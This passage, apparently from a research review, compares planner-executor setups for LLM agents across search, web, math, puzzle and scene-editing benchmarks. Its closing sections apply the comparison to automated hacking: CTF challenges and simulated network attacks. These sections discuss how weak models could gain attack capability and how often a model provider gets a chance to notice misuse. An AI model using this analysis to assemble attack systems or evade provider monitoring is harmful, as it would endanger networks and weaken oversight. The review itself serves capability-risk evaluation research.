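| Kimi K2.5 | $2.2 | 15.2 | 70.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | $1.5 | 5.8 | 64.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.4 | 7.4 | 43.5% |
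| gpt-oss-20b | $1.0 | 6.7 | 55.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.0 | −0.3 | 31.7% |

Five of the nine planners spent more than $2 on Opus and gained 15 to 19 points from it. Three spent between $1 and $1.50 and gained 6 or 7 points. Opus, as planner, spent nothing and gained nothing. Lower spending could also mean that a planner set shorter subtasks, so cost is an imperfect measure of delegation. But spending and gains match closely enough to suggest that bypass varies in degree and that it affected four of the planners.

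The grid looks very different if you keep only the five planners that apparently delegated freely. The executor's identity then accounts for 94% of the variation and the planner's for 1%. The remaining 5% is close to what chance could produce with about 200 questions in each cell. The five planners' averages lie between 59% and 63%, while the executors' range from 35% to 73%. So when the planner passes on the work, the executor limits the result, and there is almost no sign of an interaction between the two roles.

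Haiku 4.5's poor results as an executor remain unexplained. They are part of the 94%, but they can't reflect a lack of ability with tools. The scoring may be partly responsible. Hua and colleagues describe it as exact match, but the HotpotQA percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, so the score may give partial credit for overlapping words. Either method would give a low score to a model that put the right answer inside a long sentence. This could also have lowered Opus's score when it answered alone.

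### Why the search study found the opposite

In the search study, stronger planners helped much more than stronger executors, even though many of its questions came from the same collection as AgentOpt's. The most important difference between the two experiments is how they handled questions the planner answered without the executor. The search study excluded the questions its planner answered without a search, about 6% of the total. Applying that rule to AgentOpt would remove every question from the seven pairings in which Opus never called the executor.

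Bypassing the executor also lowered scores much more in AgentOpt than in the search study. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the search study's strongest planner, would have lost less than three points by answering from memory instead of directing the smallest executor. In AgentOpt, Opus scored 32% from memory, only a few points below DeepSeek's score from memory, but its competitors could reach more than 70%, probably because their executors searched ten supplied paragraphs instead of a copy of Wikipedia. A planner's willingness to delegate matters most when the executor has access to something the planner lacks.

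The two systems also differ in which model writes the answer. The search study used a separate model for this. In AgentOpt's two-stage design, the executor's reply seems to become the answer when the planner delegates, so upgrading the executor probably upgrades the writer too. Some of the executor's 94% may therefore come from better reading and wording at the end.

The studies may also differ in the number of rounds. The search study allowed four, so a good planner could notice a bad report and ask again. Hua and colleagues give neither the number of rounds nor the planner's instructions for HotpotQA. If their planner ran only once, it had little opportunity to show its strength, and an executor given the original question could repair a poor plan.

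For Opus, the AgentOpt result measures its tendency to delegate under one set of instructions and how much it can recall. It provides no evidence of how well Opus can plan, because Opus produced hardly any plans. For the five planners that did delegate, the result is better evidence of ability. Kimi K2.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were 38 points apart on GPQA, but as planners they were only 3 points apart, with Claude 3 Haiku ahead. Planning these questions was evidently easy enough for all five, though the search study's smallest planner, with 1.7 billion parameters, might not have managed it.

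### Three planners, three executors and four kinds of plan

The web-agent experiment in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) avoids the bypass problem because the planner cannot act. It uses WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop and a map service. The planner sees the user's goal and a screenshot of the first page, writes one plan and never revises it. The executor then has up to 30 actions to complete the task.

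The experiment tested every pairing of three models as planner and executor: GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. As single agents, they had completed 29.0%, 23.5% and 30.7% of all 381 tasks respectively, so the pairings varied the kind of model more than its strength. The planners wrote plans in four formats: the usual numbered list of steps, an unordered checklist of conditions to meet, a short pseudocode program, and a paragraph describing what to do.

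The test used only the 158 hardest tasks, which five models had failed in all 25 attempts without a separate planner. Each combination of planner, executor and format attempted every task five times.

Zambrano and colleagues conclude that separating the roles reveals complementary strengths, with GPT-4.1 mini better suited to planning and Gemini to execution. They base this mainly on the achievement rate, the share of tasks that a combination solved at least once in five attempts. GPT-4.1 mini as planner with Gemini as executor reached 10.7%, the highest in the study. Pairs of different models averaged 6.1%, compared with 5.2% for models paired with themselves.

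But solving more tasks once is not the same as succeeding more often. The researchers split the ordinary success rate into two factors:

success rate = achievement rate × consistency

Consistency is the share of attempts that succeeded on tasks the combination solved at least once. The advantage of mixing disappears in the success rates, which are 2.8% for mixed pairs and 3.0% for models paired with themselves. The mixed pairs solved a few more tasks at least once, but less reliably. An attacker who can recognise success and try again would care about the achievement rate, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, though a high rate is also partly due to luck.

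Averaged over formats, success rates again varied more with the executor than with the planner. The three planners averaged between 2.7% and 3.0%. Among the executors, Gemini averaged 4.2% and the other two about 2.2%. With Gemini as executor, the rate was 4.1% or 4.2% whichever model planned. However, the success rates are so close to zero that a floor effect could hide an interaction between planner and executor.

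The format of the plan shows more sign of depending on the partner. These are the success rates for each format and executor, averaged over the three planners:

| Plan format | GPT-4.1 mini as executor | Qwen as executor | Gemini as executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Checklist | 1.4% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Pseudocode | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Narrative paragraph | 3.6% | 2.2% | 4.7% |

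GPT-4.1 mini did more than twice as well with a paragraph as with a checklist, while Qwen did slightly better with the checklist. By the published standard errors, this interaction between format and executor would be well beyond chance, but those errors are too small. They match a calculation that treats all 790 runs of a combination as independent, even though the runs include five attempts at each task. This pair of formats also stands out only after looking at many possible comparisons. The pattern makes the experiment worth repeating on easier tasks, where success rates would leave more room for differences.

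On 14 easy tasks, Zambrano and colleagues saw that an overly specific plan can hold back an executor. Some plans named particular words or sections of a website, and the executor sometimes failed because it kept looking for those exact words when a more flexible search would have worked.

### Plans fitted to a particular executor

If executors need different plans, a planner could learn which plans suit its executor. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, trained small planners to do this with a method called AdaPlan-H. The planner starts with a rough plan, then writes up to two more detailed versions, depending on the task. To create the training data, the researchers had an executor try each candidate plan several times. They kept the plan with the highest average reward and broke ties in favor of fewer levels of detail.

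The planners were tested on the household tasks of ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. One comparison suggests that how well a plan suits the executor can matter more than the planner's size. Without a plan, the executor Qwen2.5-7B completed 71.7% of the ALFWorld tasks that resembled the training set. Plans from the much larger GPT-4o, which had examples in its prompt but no training for the job, lowered this to 56.4%. Plans from a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters raised it to 85.0%. On ScienceWorld, however, GPT-4o's plans helped the same executor.

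Tan and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in all four planner-executor combinations. The figures below are percentages of tasks completed in ALFWorld and average scores out of 100 in ScienceWorld. "Familiar" tasks resemble the training set and "new" ones do not.

| Test | Llama plans, Llama executes | Qwen plans, Llama executes | Llama plans, Qwen executes | Qwen plans, Qwen executes |
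|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 54.3 | 39.3 | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| ALFWorld, new | 59.0 | 39.6 | 76.9 | 73.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 58.8 | 56.0 | 59.3 | 52.3 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 55.3 | 56.6 | 52.4 | 55.0 |

In ALFWorld, both roles matter. Using Qwen instead of Llama as executor adds about 25 points on average, and using Llama instead of Qwen as planner adds about 12. On the new tasks, the better planner adds 19 points for the weaker executor but only 3 for the stronger one, an interaction of −16 points. With 134 tasks, the interaction's standard error is about 8, so the effect is at the edge of what chance could explain. In ScienceWorld, every effect is small, and the planner that does better on familiar tasks does worse on new ones.

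Tan and colleagues, though, trained each planner in this grid on plans they had scored with the executor it would later direct. "Llama plans" therefore refers to one trained planner when Llama executes and another when Qwen does. The grid compares how well each model can adapt to a partner, and no cell shows how a planner performs with an executor it was not trained with.

Their main experiment does contain such a swap, because it used Llama to score the plans for every executor. Tan and colleagues say that scoring the plans with Qwen instead led to significantly better results when Qwen executed them. This is true in ScienceWorld, where matching the planner to its executor raised the scores by 14 and 8 points, but in ALFWorld the matched planner did worse by 10 and 12 points. Training a planner with the executor it will work with evidently does not always produce a better team, perhaps because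 a more capable executor succeeds with almost any plan in some tasks, which leaves the planner little to learn from.

### Executors that depart from the plan

Any comparison of planners assumes that the executor uses the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested this assumption by having three models write plans and then carry them out in an ordinary loop, choosing one action at a time. A program checked whether the planned steps occurred in order, allowing extra actions in between.

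Most runs failed the check. The models kept to the structure of their plans in 22 to 27% of runs on ALFWorld, 12 to 25% on software repairs, 28 to 45% on Mind2Web (a set of recorded web tasks) and 42 to 68% on WebArena. They kept to long plans least often. On Mind2Web, for instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 39% of plans with four or five steps and 6% of plans with more than ten. A longer plan has more steps to miss, so some decline would occur even if the models were equally likely to follow every step.

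The check is rough. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the program scored 0.31 and 0.34 against two human judges, who scored only 0.35 against each other. People evidently find it hard to tell whether an agent followed a plan, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall finding.

Plan quality had little to do with success. A language model rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and the ratings' correlation with task success was never above 0.18. The search method tries several plans and picks the best attempt. DeepSeek's plans received a lower average rating with this method (2.53) than in the ordinary loop (2.84), but DeepSeek completed almost twice as many tasks with it.

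The same model filled both roles in each run, so this does not test planner strength against executor strength. It does suggest another reason why planners can look interchangeable in a grid. If executors ignore most of what they are told, a better plan cannot improve the result. That could explain why the choice of planner mattered so little in the study by Zambrano and colleagues, where the executor received the plan as text and could depart from it.

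The researchers also found that an apparent benefit of matching the planning method to the task came from having more attempts. They used three planning methods on every ALFWorld task (leaving out the search method, which already makes several attempts) and counted a task as solved if any of the three worked. For DeepSeek, this solved 90% of tasks, compared with 84% for the best single method, but three attempts with that single method solved 96%. Anyone who searches for ideal pairings should run the same check, because a developer who picks the best partner for each task after seeing the results could also mistake the benefit of extra attempts for the benefit of a good match.

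### Teams of mixed strength

Mixed teams are attractive mainly because they are cheaper. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind the search study, built software that chooses a model and a prompt for each agent in a team. It chooses from five models, ranging from the small Qwen3.5-4B to the large DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When it evaluates a change to one agent, it also considers the effect on the agents that receive that agent's output and on the final answer, which is consistent with the pairing view.

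Among teams with a central coordinator, the mixed team averaged 70.40 over five benchmarks. A team using only DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with optimised prompts, averaged 69.79 and cost almost seven times as much to run. On HotpotQA, the mixed team scored 63.80% and the DeepSeek team scored 62.80%.

The mixed team's lead comes entirely from a set of mathematics problems, on which it solved 11 more out of 256 than the uniform team. On the other four benchmarks together, the uniform team was slightly ahead. It is fair to conclude that a carefully chosen mixture can match a team of strong models at a much lower price. A single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with an optimised prompt averaged 68.25 at about the same cost as the mixed team, so using a team added about two points.

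The experiment provides little evidence about which role needed the strong model. Cai, Xian and colleagues searched for prompts and models together, so a weak model in the winning team had a prompt tuned to it, which a stronger replacement would lack. Measuring each role's contribution would require upgrading one agent at a time and retuning the prompt after each change.

### What remains when the planner has to delegate

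Critics of the pairing view can reply that much of its evidence comes from loosely controlled harnesses. In a stricter test, they would give the planner no tool except delegation, use the same model to write every answer, and record which steps of the plan the executor carried out. If a large interaction between planner strength and executor strength remained under those conditions, the difficulty would depend on the pairing.

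Anthropic's search test comes close to this one, because its planners had no search tool of their own. In it, Claude Opus 4.5 planned better than Sonnet 4.5 with all three sizes of executor. The test used an earlier version of Opus and a different set of questions, but the result makes it unlikely that Opus models are simply bad at planning searches. The reversal in AgentOpt would probably disappear if the planner had to delegate.

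In PEAR, where the executor has to carry out the planner's steps exactly, the Gemini grid still had an interaction of 19 points. The other two grids had no clear interaction. So the pairing sometimes matters even when neither model can bypass the other, but there is little evidence for large effects of this kind.

A defender of the view could answer that a fixed harness isn't neutral. If every planner must write a checklist, the experiment favours executors that work well with checklists, and Zambrano and colleagues' results suggest that such preferences may be real. To address this, researchers could give every pairing the same small budget for adjusting its prompts and plan format, then test each pairing on fresh tasks. If an interaction disappeared after this adjustment, it was caused by poor communication between the models, which a competent builder could fix.

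Running the system without forcing the planner to delegate would still be useful, since that shows its default behavior, but default results can badly understate what a system could do. An evaluator who tested only Opus in both roles of the HotpotQA system would have recorded 32%, although a user might have raised that to around 70% by telling the planner to use its executor.

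## Can training, repetition or finer splitting make a weak model sufficient?

Telling a planner to use its executor takes almost no effort, but other kinds of help take more. Someone can train a weak model for its role, run it several times, give it smaller pieces of work or move part of the job into ordinary software. If such help is enough, the role's difficulty could be reduced. People who think planning is the hard part expect low-effort help to work for executors and fail for planners, while those who think execution is the hard part expect the opposite.

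### A small executor for the command line

The fine-tuned search executor that caught up with a much larger model had a narrow job. *Terminus-4B* (Garg, Nitin and Huang, 2026) tried the same approach with software repair. The planner edits a project's code to fix a reported problem. To check a fix, it has to build the project and run its tests, which can produce tens of thousands of tokens of output. It can pass that work to an executor that has only a command line and reports the outcome of each command in a few lines. In one example, the executor ran nine commands and reported that all 769 unit tests had passed but another test had failed because of an outdated reference file. The planner used 740,000 tokens on the whole repair, compared with 2.46 million when it ran the commands itself.

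The executor was Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Garg and colleagues first trained it to imitate recordings of frontier models doing the same job. It then practised on about 2,700 tasks, and a frontier model graded each attempt by comparing it with a frontier model's attempt at the same task.

The planner Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 30% of the 731 software problems in SWE-Bench Pro, whether it had no executor or used the trained model, the untrained model or another frontier model as its executor. Training the executor did not raise the success rate, because the untrained model was already good enough for this planner, but it did save the planner work. The planner ran a command itself after 27% of its requests to the untrained executor, 14% of its requests to the trained one, and 4 to 6% of its requests to frontier models.

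In a stricter test on 150 C# programming problems, Garg and colleagues took away the planner's own command line. The success rate stayed between 44 and 48% with every executor. The planner had to call the untrained executor again 1.51 times per problem, compared with 0.89 times for both the trained one and Opus. With so few problems, the margin of error on a difference between two executors is about 11 points if the runs are independent, so the test could have missed a moderate gap. All the planners were also frontier models. A weak planner might not recognise a bad report, in which case the executor's quality could matter much more.

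### Training for a whole task

A model of the same size does far worse when it also has to plan the work. In *LiteCoder*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to complete whole command-line tasks alone. The scores below are success rates on Terminal Bench Pro.

| Size | General-purpose model | Model trained for command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| 30 billion parameters | 20.5% | 31.5% |

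Training closed most of the gap between the 4-billion-parameter model and the untrained larger one. But the larger model also gained 11 points from training, so the gap between the two trained models was 16 points, almost the same as the 17 points between the untrained ones. Whether training closes the gap therefore depends on whether the larger model is trained too. Someone who wants to know whether a small model can reach a fixed level of danger should compare it with that level, and can ignore the larger model's gains.

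Training can also outweigh a large difference in size. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained for command-line work scored 27.4% on a related test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 23.9% for a 480-billion-parameter coding model and 3.37% for the general-purpose Qwen3-32B. An experiment that ranked these three models by parameter count would classify the highest-scoring one as weak.

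### Small planners that direct stronger models

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained the planner instead, using Qwen3-8B. Its executors included GPT-5, smaller general models, and models that specialise in mathematics or code. The planner could also search the web and run programs. They trained it by trial and error, rewarding it for correct answers, low cost, speed and using the tools the user preferred.

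They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many disciplines), FRAMES (factual questions) and τ²-Bench (calling software functions correctly). The scores are percentages.

| Test | Untrained, with search and code tools only | Untrained, with other models as executors too | Trained, with the same executors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.7 | 30.6 | 37.1 |
| FRAMES | 26.5 | 68.9 | 76.3 |
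| τ²-Bench | 40.7 | 72.3 | 80.2 |

The trained planner slightly beat GPT-5 working alone with search and code tools, which scored 35.1, 74.0 and 77.7, and it cost less than a third as much on the first two tests. But 80 to 85% of the planner's improvement in each row came before any training, when it got access to stronger models. In these tests, a small planner was already useful if someone else supplied strong executors, and training added another 7 or 8 points.

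The result may be weaker evidence about planning than it appears. An executor as strong as GPT-5 can answer some of these questions whole, and the untrained planner relied heavily on it. If a planner merely forwards a question, the experiment doesn't test its ability to divide the question, just as a bypass doesn't test an executor's ability. Su and colleagues counted which models each planner called, but those counts don't show whether the planner sent a well-chosen subtask or only reworded the original question.

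The small planner's lead over larger ones also does not prove that it was better at planning. GPT-5 scored 35.1% on Humanity's Last Exam without the executors, but only 21.2% as planner with all of them available, when it sent most of its calls to the weaker GPT-5 mini. Better instructions might have corrected this habit, as they might have corrected Opus's on HotpotQA.

Su and colleagues then replaced the models that served as executors with ones that the planner had not met in training. The new set included Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o but not GPT-5. Together with the earlier scores, this gives a grid of trained and untrained planners with two sets of executors:

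| Test | Untrained planner, new executors | Trained planner, new executors | Untrained planner, original executors | Trained planner, original executors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.6 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 37.1 |
| FRAMES | 34.9 | 73.8 | 68.9 | 76.3 |
| τ²-Bench | 38.3 | 48.8 | 72.3 | 80.2 |

Training helped with both sets of executors, so the planner had learned more than how particular models behave. On FRAMES, training almost made up for the change of executors. On the other two tests it fell well short, adding 7 to 11 points, while the original executors added 15 to 34. An attacker with this planner would still need access to strong models on every task.

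### Training a model to divide problems

The planner in *ToolOrchestra* learned mainly which tool or model to call. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to split mathematics problems into parts. A model first writes at least three subproblems. It then receives them with the original problem, solves them in order and gives a final answer.

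During training, the model wrote four sets of subproblems for each problem and tried to solve the problem eight times using each set. A set earned no reward if all eight attempts failed and another set led to a correct answer. The researchers had to require at least three subproblems per set, because without a minimum the model stopped producing useful ones and went back to solving the problem directly.

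The scores below are average percentages of correct answers on four sets of competition problems. Liang and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each way of working.

| Model | Solves directly | Divides first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 37.5 | 46.1 |
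| Qwen3-4B, after longer training on hard problems | 49.9 | 51.3 |

Before training, dividing a problem made both models worse at solving it, and the older one solved almost nothing. An untrained weak planner can evidently lower performance even when the solver sees the original question. After training, dividing problems improved both models' results.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Liang and colleagues emphasise a lead of 8.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, but more than half of that lead arose because training the model to solve problems directly lowered its score from 42.7 to 37.5. In the longer training, where neither method went wrong, dividing first was ahead by only 1.4 points. The same model also filled both roles, so the results cannot show whether it learned to write better subproblems or to make better use of them.

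This training needed thousands of problems with known answers, but it did not need a stronger model to demonstrate how to divide them well. That is evidence that a weak planner can learn without a strong one to teach it, at least where software can check the final answer.

Repetition gave larger gains than training here. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model solved 42.7% of the problems in a single direct attempt and 72.1% at least once in 32 attempts. Benefiting from the extra attempts requires a way to choose among them.

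### Voting until one answer is ahead

Meyerson and colleagues chose each move in their million-move puzzle by vote, so nobody had to recognise the correct one. Their system asks a model repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other answer. If k is 3, three identical answers are enough. If one of the first three differs, the leading answer needs four votes to one.

Let p be the chance that a single answer is correct. To be cautious, the researchers assume that all wrong answers agree with each other, which makes the vote as hard to win as possible. They also assume that errors are independent. Then:

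chance that the vote is correct = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

A task of s steps succeeds if every vote is correct, so its chance of success is this number multiplied by itself s times.

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would, without voting, make about a thousand mistakes on the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For this model, the ratio (1 − p) / p is about 0.001, so with k = 2 each vote has about a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. That still amounts to about one mistake in the whole puzzle, and the system succeeds 35% of the time. With k = 3, the chance per vote falls to about one in a billion, and the system succeeds 99.9% of the time.

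To find the lead needed for a chosen chance of success t, solve for k and round up:

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p) / p)

The table gives results for the million-move puzzle at a 95% chance of success. The average number of votes is roughly k / (2p − 1).

| Accuracy of a single answer | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
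| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

Repetition can make up for much of an executor's weakness. With voting, a model that is right 99.9% of the time needs a winning margin only one vote larger for a task a thousand times longer. A model that is right 90% of the time would hardly ever get through 50 moves without voting, but with it could finish the puzzle using a little over three times as many calls as the 99.9% model.

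Voting cannot correct a step that the model usually gets wrong in the same way. If the model is right 40% of the time and all its wrong answers agree, a vote that ends when one answer leads by three is correct only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead makes it worse. One such step is enough to make the whole task fail, so accuracy on the hardest step matters more than average accuracy.

In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini with k = 3 and made no mistakes. Errors were fairly independent: in two separate runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. But a few moves were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds. The researchers also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted instead of repairing them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, and discarding them made it less common for the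 first two votes on a move to both be wrong.

More expensive models would not have been worth the price, because small models that answer without lengthy reasoning made about as few mistakes on single moves as reasoning models did. The model with the lowest projected cost was gpt-oss-20B, which anyone can download, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because its online service was more dependable.

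### Why the steps have to be small

Voting works best when each model has very little to do. If an executor has to produce m moves at once, its whole answer is correct with a chance of only p^m. Wrong answers can differ in countless ways, so fewer and fewer answers match. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the expected cost of the whole task is approximately:

cost = c × s × k / (p^(m − 1) × (2p − 1))

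Here c is the cost of one move. If the model gets 99% of moves right, giving each executor 100 moves instead of one would about double the cost of the million-move puzzle, even though there would be fewer votes and each could be decided by a smaller lead. Giving each executor 1,000 moves would multiply the cost by about 17,000.

Finer splitting makes repetition practical, and the effects of the two are hard to separate in this experiment. Splitting also shifts work onto whoever does it, since a plan with a million entries needs a million correct instructions.

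### The parts that the researchers supplied

Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle into single moves beforehand, gave every model the overall strategy, and specified how to describe the position of the disks to the next model. Each model needed only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The researchers describe finding good decompositions automatically as a separate, unsolved problem.

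The strategy was not hard to find, since models usually suggested the same one when the researchers asked without supplying it. An ordinary program can also solve the puzzle without any model. A less familiar task could need a stronger planner.

Correct answers to the puzzle also look the same, so software could count votes by checking whether the moves matched. Many tasks lack this property. Two working programs, or two good summaries of a document, may share almost no text. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether such answers are equivalent, but then its errors would affect the vote too.

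This is a greater obstacle for planners, because there are usually many reasonable ways to divide a task. The researchers have begun testing a more general version of their system, in which some models propose ways to split a task in two and others vote for one of the proposals. The process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. They describe the first results on multiplying large numbers as promising. But there are well-known methods for splitting up multiplication, so success there would not show that a vote among weak planners can find a division that none of them would usually propose.

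### Moving the work into ordinary software

Sometimes a program can compute the answer, so no vote is needed. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) tested this in an editor for three-dimensional scenes, which turns requests that users type in everyday language into commands. To make a car's wheels red, for instance, the system would have to find the wheels, choose the operation that changes colour and fill in the value "red".

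Gowda compared nine models, from a half-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At first, each model had to do the whole job. Then ordinary software split requests with several commands, and it found the objects and chose the operation wherever the request was clear. The models then only had to extract values, settle ambiguous cases and name unlabeled objects.

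| Part of the job | Test items | Models do everything | Software does its part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the operation | 22 | 9–100% | 86% for all nine models |
| Finding the objects | 22 | 5–68% | 91% for eight models, 86% for one |
| Handling requests with several commands | 13 | 0–85% | 85% for seven models, 77% for two |
| Extracting values | 22 | 68–95% | 86–95% |
| Labelling objects | 9 | 67–100% | 67–100% |

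The smallest model's overall score rose from 27% to 85%, while the best model's rose only from 89% to 90%. Dividing a request into commands is a planner's job, and here a program did most of it. This is one of the few results in which help without training removed nearly all of a weak model's disadvantage at planning.

After the change, accuracy at choosing an operation doesn't vary with the strength of the model, because the software selects the operation before the model answers and selects the same one for every model. Accuracy at labelling still rises with model strength, because the models still do that work. A researcher can plot accuracy against model strength for each part of a job to find out which part still requires ability.

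A flat line needs checking, however, because floor and ceiling effects can also produce one. The models still extracted the values in this experiment, but the line for that step became almost flat, probably because the remaining question was easy. Gowda's logs resolve this question for the operations, because they show that the software chose 31 of the 32 recorded. Without such logs, a flat line could be as misleading as the HotpotQA scores with Opus as planner.

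Performance that is flat across models can also be poor. The software failed on three of the 22 items, and a stronger model could do little about that because it no longer chose the operation. Six of the nine models had chosen correctly at least 95% of the time by themselves, so the software made their results worse.

The evidence is thin. The experiment used only 88 test items, and the labelling scores of 67% to 100% represent six to nine correct answers out of nine. Most of the frontier models ran only once. The experiment covers one kind of task, and Gowda describes similar designs in other areas but did not measure them. He is also the sole author and built the editor himself.

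### Who pays for the help?

Gowda's software can find "the wheels" only because somebody has already labelled them, and labelling is the one part of the job he could not hand over. He concludes that the work needed to make a small model sufficient has moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. The other experiments required similar work.

| System | What came from outside | When it was needed |
|---|---|---|
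| Command-line executor (*Terminus-4B*) | Recordings and grades from frontier models | During training |
| Small planner (Su and colleagues) | Strong executors, and grades from GPT-5 | Executors for every task, grades during training |
| Dividing mathematics problems (Liang and colleagues) | Problems with known answers | During training |
| Million-move puzzle (Meyerson and colleagues) | A strategy and a division into moves | Once, before the run |
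| Scene editor (Gowda) | Software and labels | Software once, labels for each scene |

Garg and colleagues tested whether their small executor needed a strong model's help by leaving out the first stage of training, in which it imitated frontier models. With practice alone, the executor's average reward showed almost no improvement and stayed near 20, whereas with imitation first it started at about 37 and rose above 50. The frontier models' recordings were therefore essential to this method. Liang and colleagues could do without such recordings because a program can mark a mathematics answer as right or wrong. A report on a failed test is much harder to mark automatically, and Garg and colleagues used a frontier model for that too.

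When a system needs strong executors for every task, as the small planner does, their provider has a chance to refuse or notice something suspicious each time. If the system needs a strong model only for training, the provider has that chance only while someone is collecting the recordings. After that, people can copy the trained model freely.

A decomposition made by an expert is even easier to copy, because it may be just a document. If the same one works for thousands of similar tasks, the expert's work is a small share of the effort each one takes, and weak models can reasonably be said to do these tasks. But if every new target needs its own analysis, the system needs the expert every time, and using small models in either role doesn't show that the role is easy.

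Experimenters can find out which is the case by preparing all the help on one set of tasks and testing the system on unseen tasks. They should record how many hours of expert work and how many tokens from strong models went into the preparation. If weak models keep their gains on the new tasks, the help has reduced the difficulty. If the gains disappear until an expert writes another decomposition, the expert was doing the difficult part.

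## Do the findings carry over to tests of dangerous capabilities?

Most experiments so far had models search, shop or do mathematics. The three views also differ on whether the same roles would be hard in hacking or in work with dangerous organisms.

In a network attack, the difficulty could shift toward either role. Execution should be harder than in a search system, where an executor may need only one or two lookups. A single step of an attack can take dozens of commands, and the answer can't be looked up in an encyclopedia. But planning should be harder too. A question about an earl's grandmother already implies the steps needed to answer it, while an attacker starts without knowing what is on the network and has to revise the plan after each discovery.

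### Strong planners with weak executors

*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested a hierarchical system on 200 capture-the-flag challenges from New York University. A separate model, the auto-prompter, first explored each challenge and wrote the planner's instructions. The planner then handed out one task at a time, and each executor started with an empty context and returned a summary.

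With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role, the system solved 19.0% of the challenges. Without the planner, a single executor working from the auto-prompter's instructions solved 14.0%. Removing the planner does not show how strong a planner has to be. Small differences here may also be noise. GPT-4o's score fell from 10.5% to 9.0% without the planner, but it fell by the same amount after a slight change to the setting that controls how random the model's output is.

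Udeshi and colleagues also kept the strong planner and gave it weaker executors from the same developer. The auto-prompter always used the planner's model.

| Strong model | Weak model | Strong in both roles | Strong planner, weak executors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | 6.5% | 5.5% |
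| Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 2.5% | 3.0% |

In total, the five systems solved 83 challenges with strong executors and 56 with weak ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop of a third, but some of it came from Llama models writing commands in the wrong format. The budget probably didn't cause the drop, because each attempt could cost up to $3, which buys more work from a cheap executor than from an expensive one.

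For every pair of models, the results lack two of the four combinations: a weak planner with strong executors, and weak models in both roles. Without these, the results can't support the researchers' conclusion that the system works best when its models are of similar strength. They show only that a strong planner does better with strong executors than with weak ones. A system with Haiku planning for Sonnet might have solved 8% of the challenges, which would make planning the harder role, or 17%, which would make it the easier one.

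These two experiments do not establish that executor strength matters more in hacking than in searching. Replacing Sonnet executors with Haiku reduced the hacking system's successes by about a third, while replacing Opus executors with Haiku in Anthropic's search test reduced them by about 6%. But the hacking system was near the bottom of its scale and the search system near the top, so the comparison depends on how the effect is measured. The stronger executors multiplied the odds of success by 1.6 in hacking and by 1.8 in Anthropic's test.

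### When software carries out the attack

In *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), the planner is a language model but the executors are ordinary programs. The planner chooses among five kinds of large task, such as scanning a network or copying data, and a program written by security specialists carries out each one. Other software tracks what the system has found and which routes are open.

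The researchers built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers, with known weaknesses and no defenders. They counted a network as a success if the system reached at least one important computer or set of data in any of five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks as a planner with these programs, and on three when it had to write its own commands.

The size of the planner made much less difference. Singer and colleagues tried ten models as planner on ten of the networks. Each model, including small ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, succeeded on six to nine networks. With only ten networks, a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

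They then kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet as planner and replaced the programs with executors that also used Sonnet. The system failed in all three networks when they replaced all five programs, but succeeded in all three when they replaced only the program for moving between computers. This seems to fit the reliability argument for the execution view, since a model that can handle one kind of task may still fail when every kind depends on it. But the researchers allowed each model executor only ten interactions per task to limit the cost, and some might have succeeded with more.

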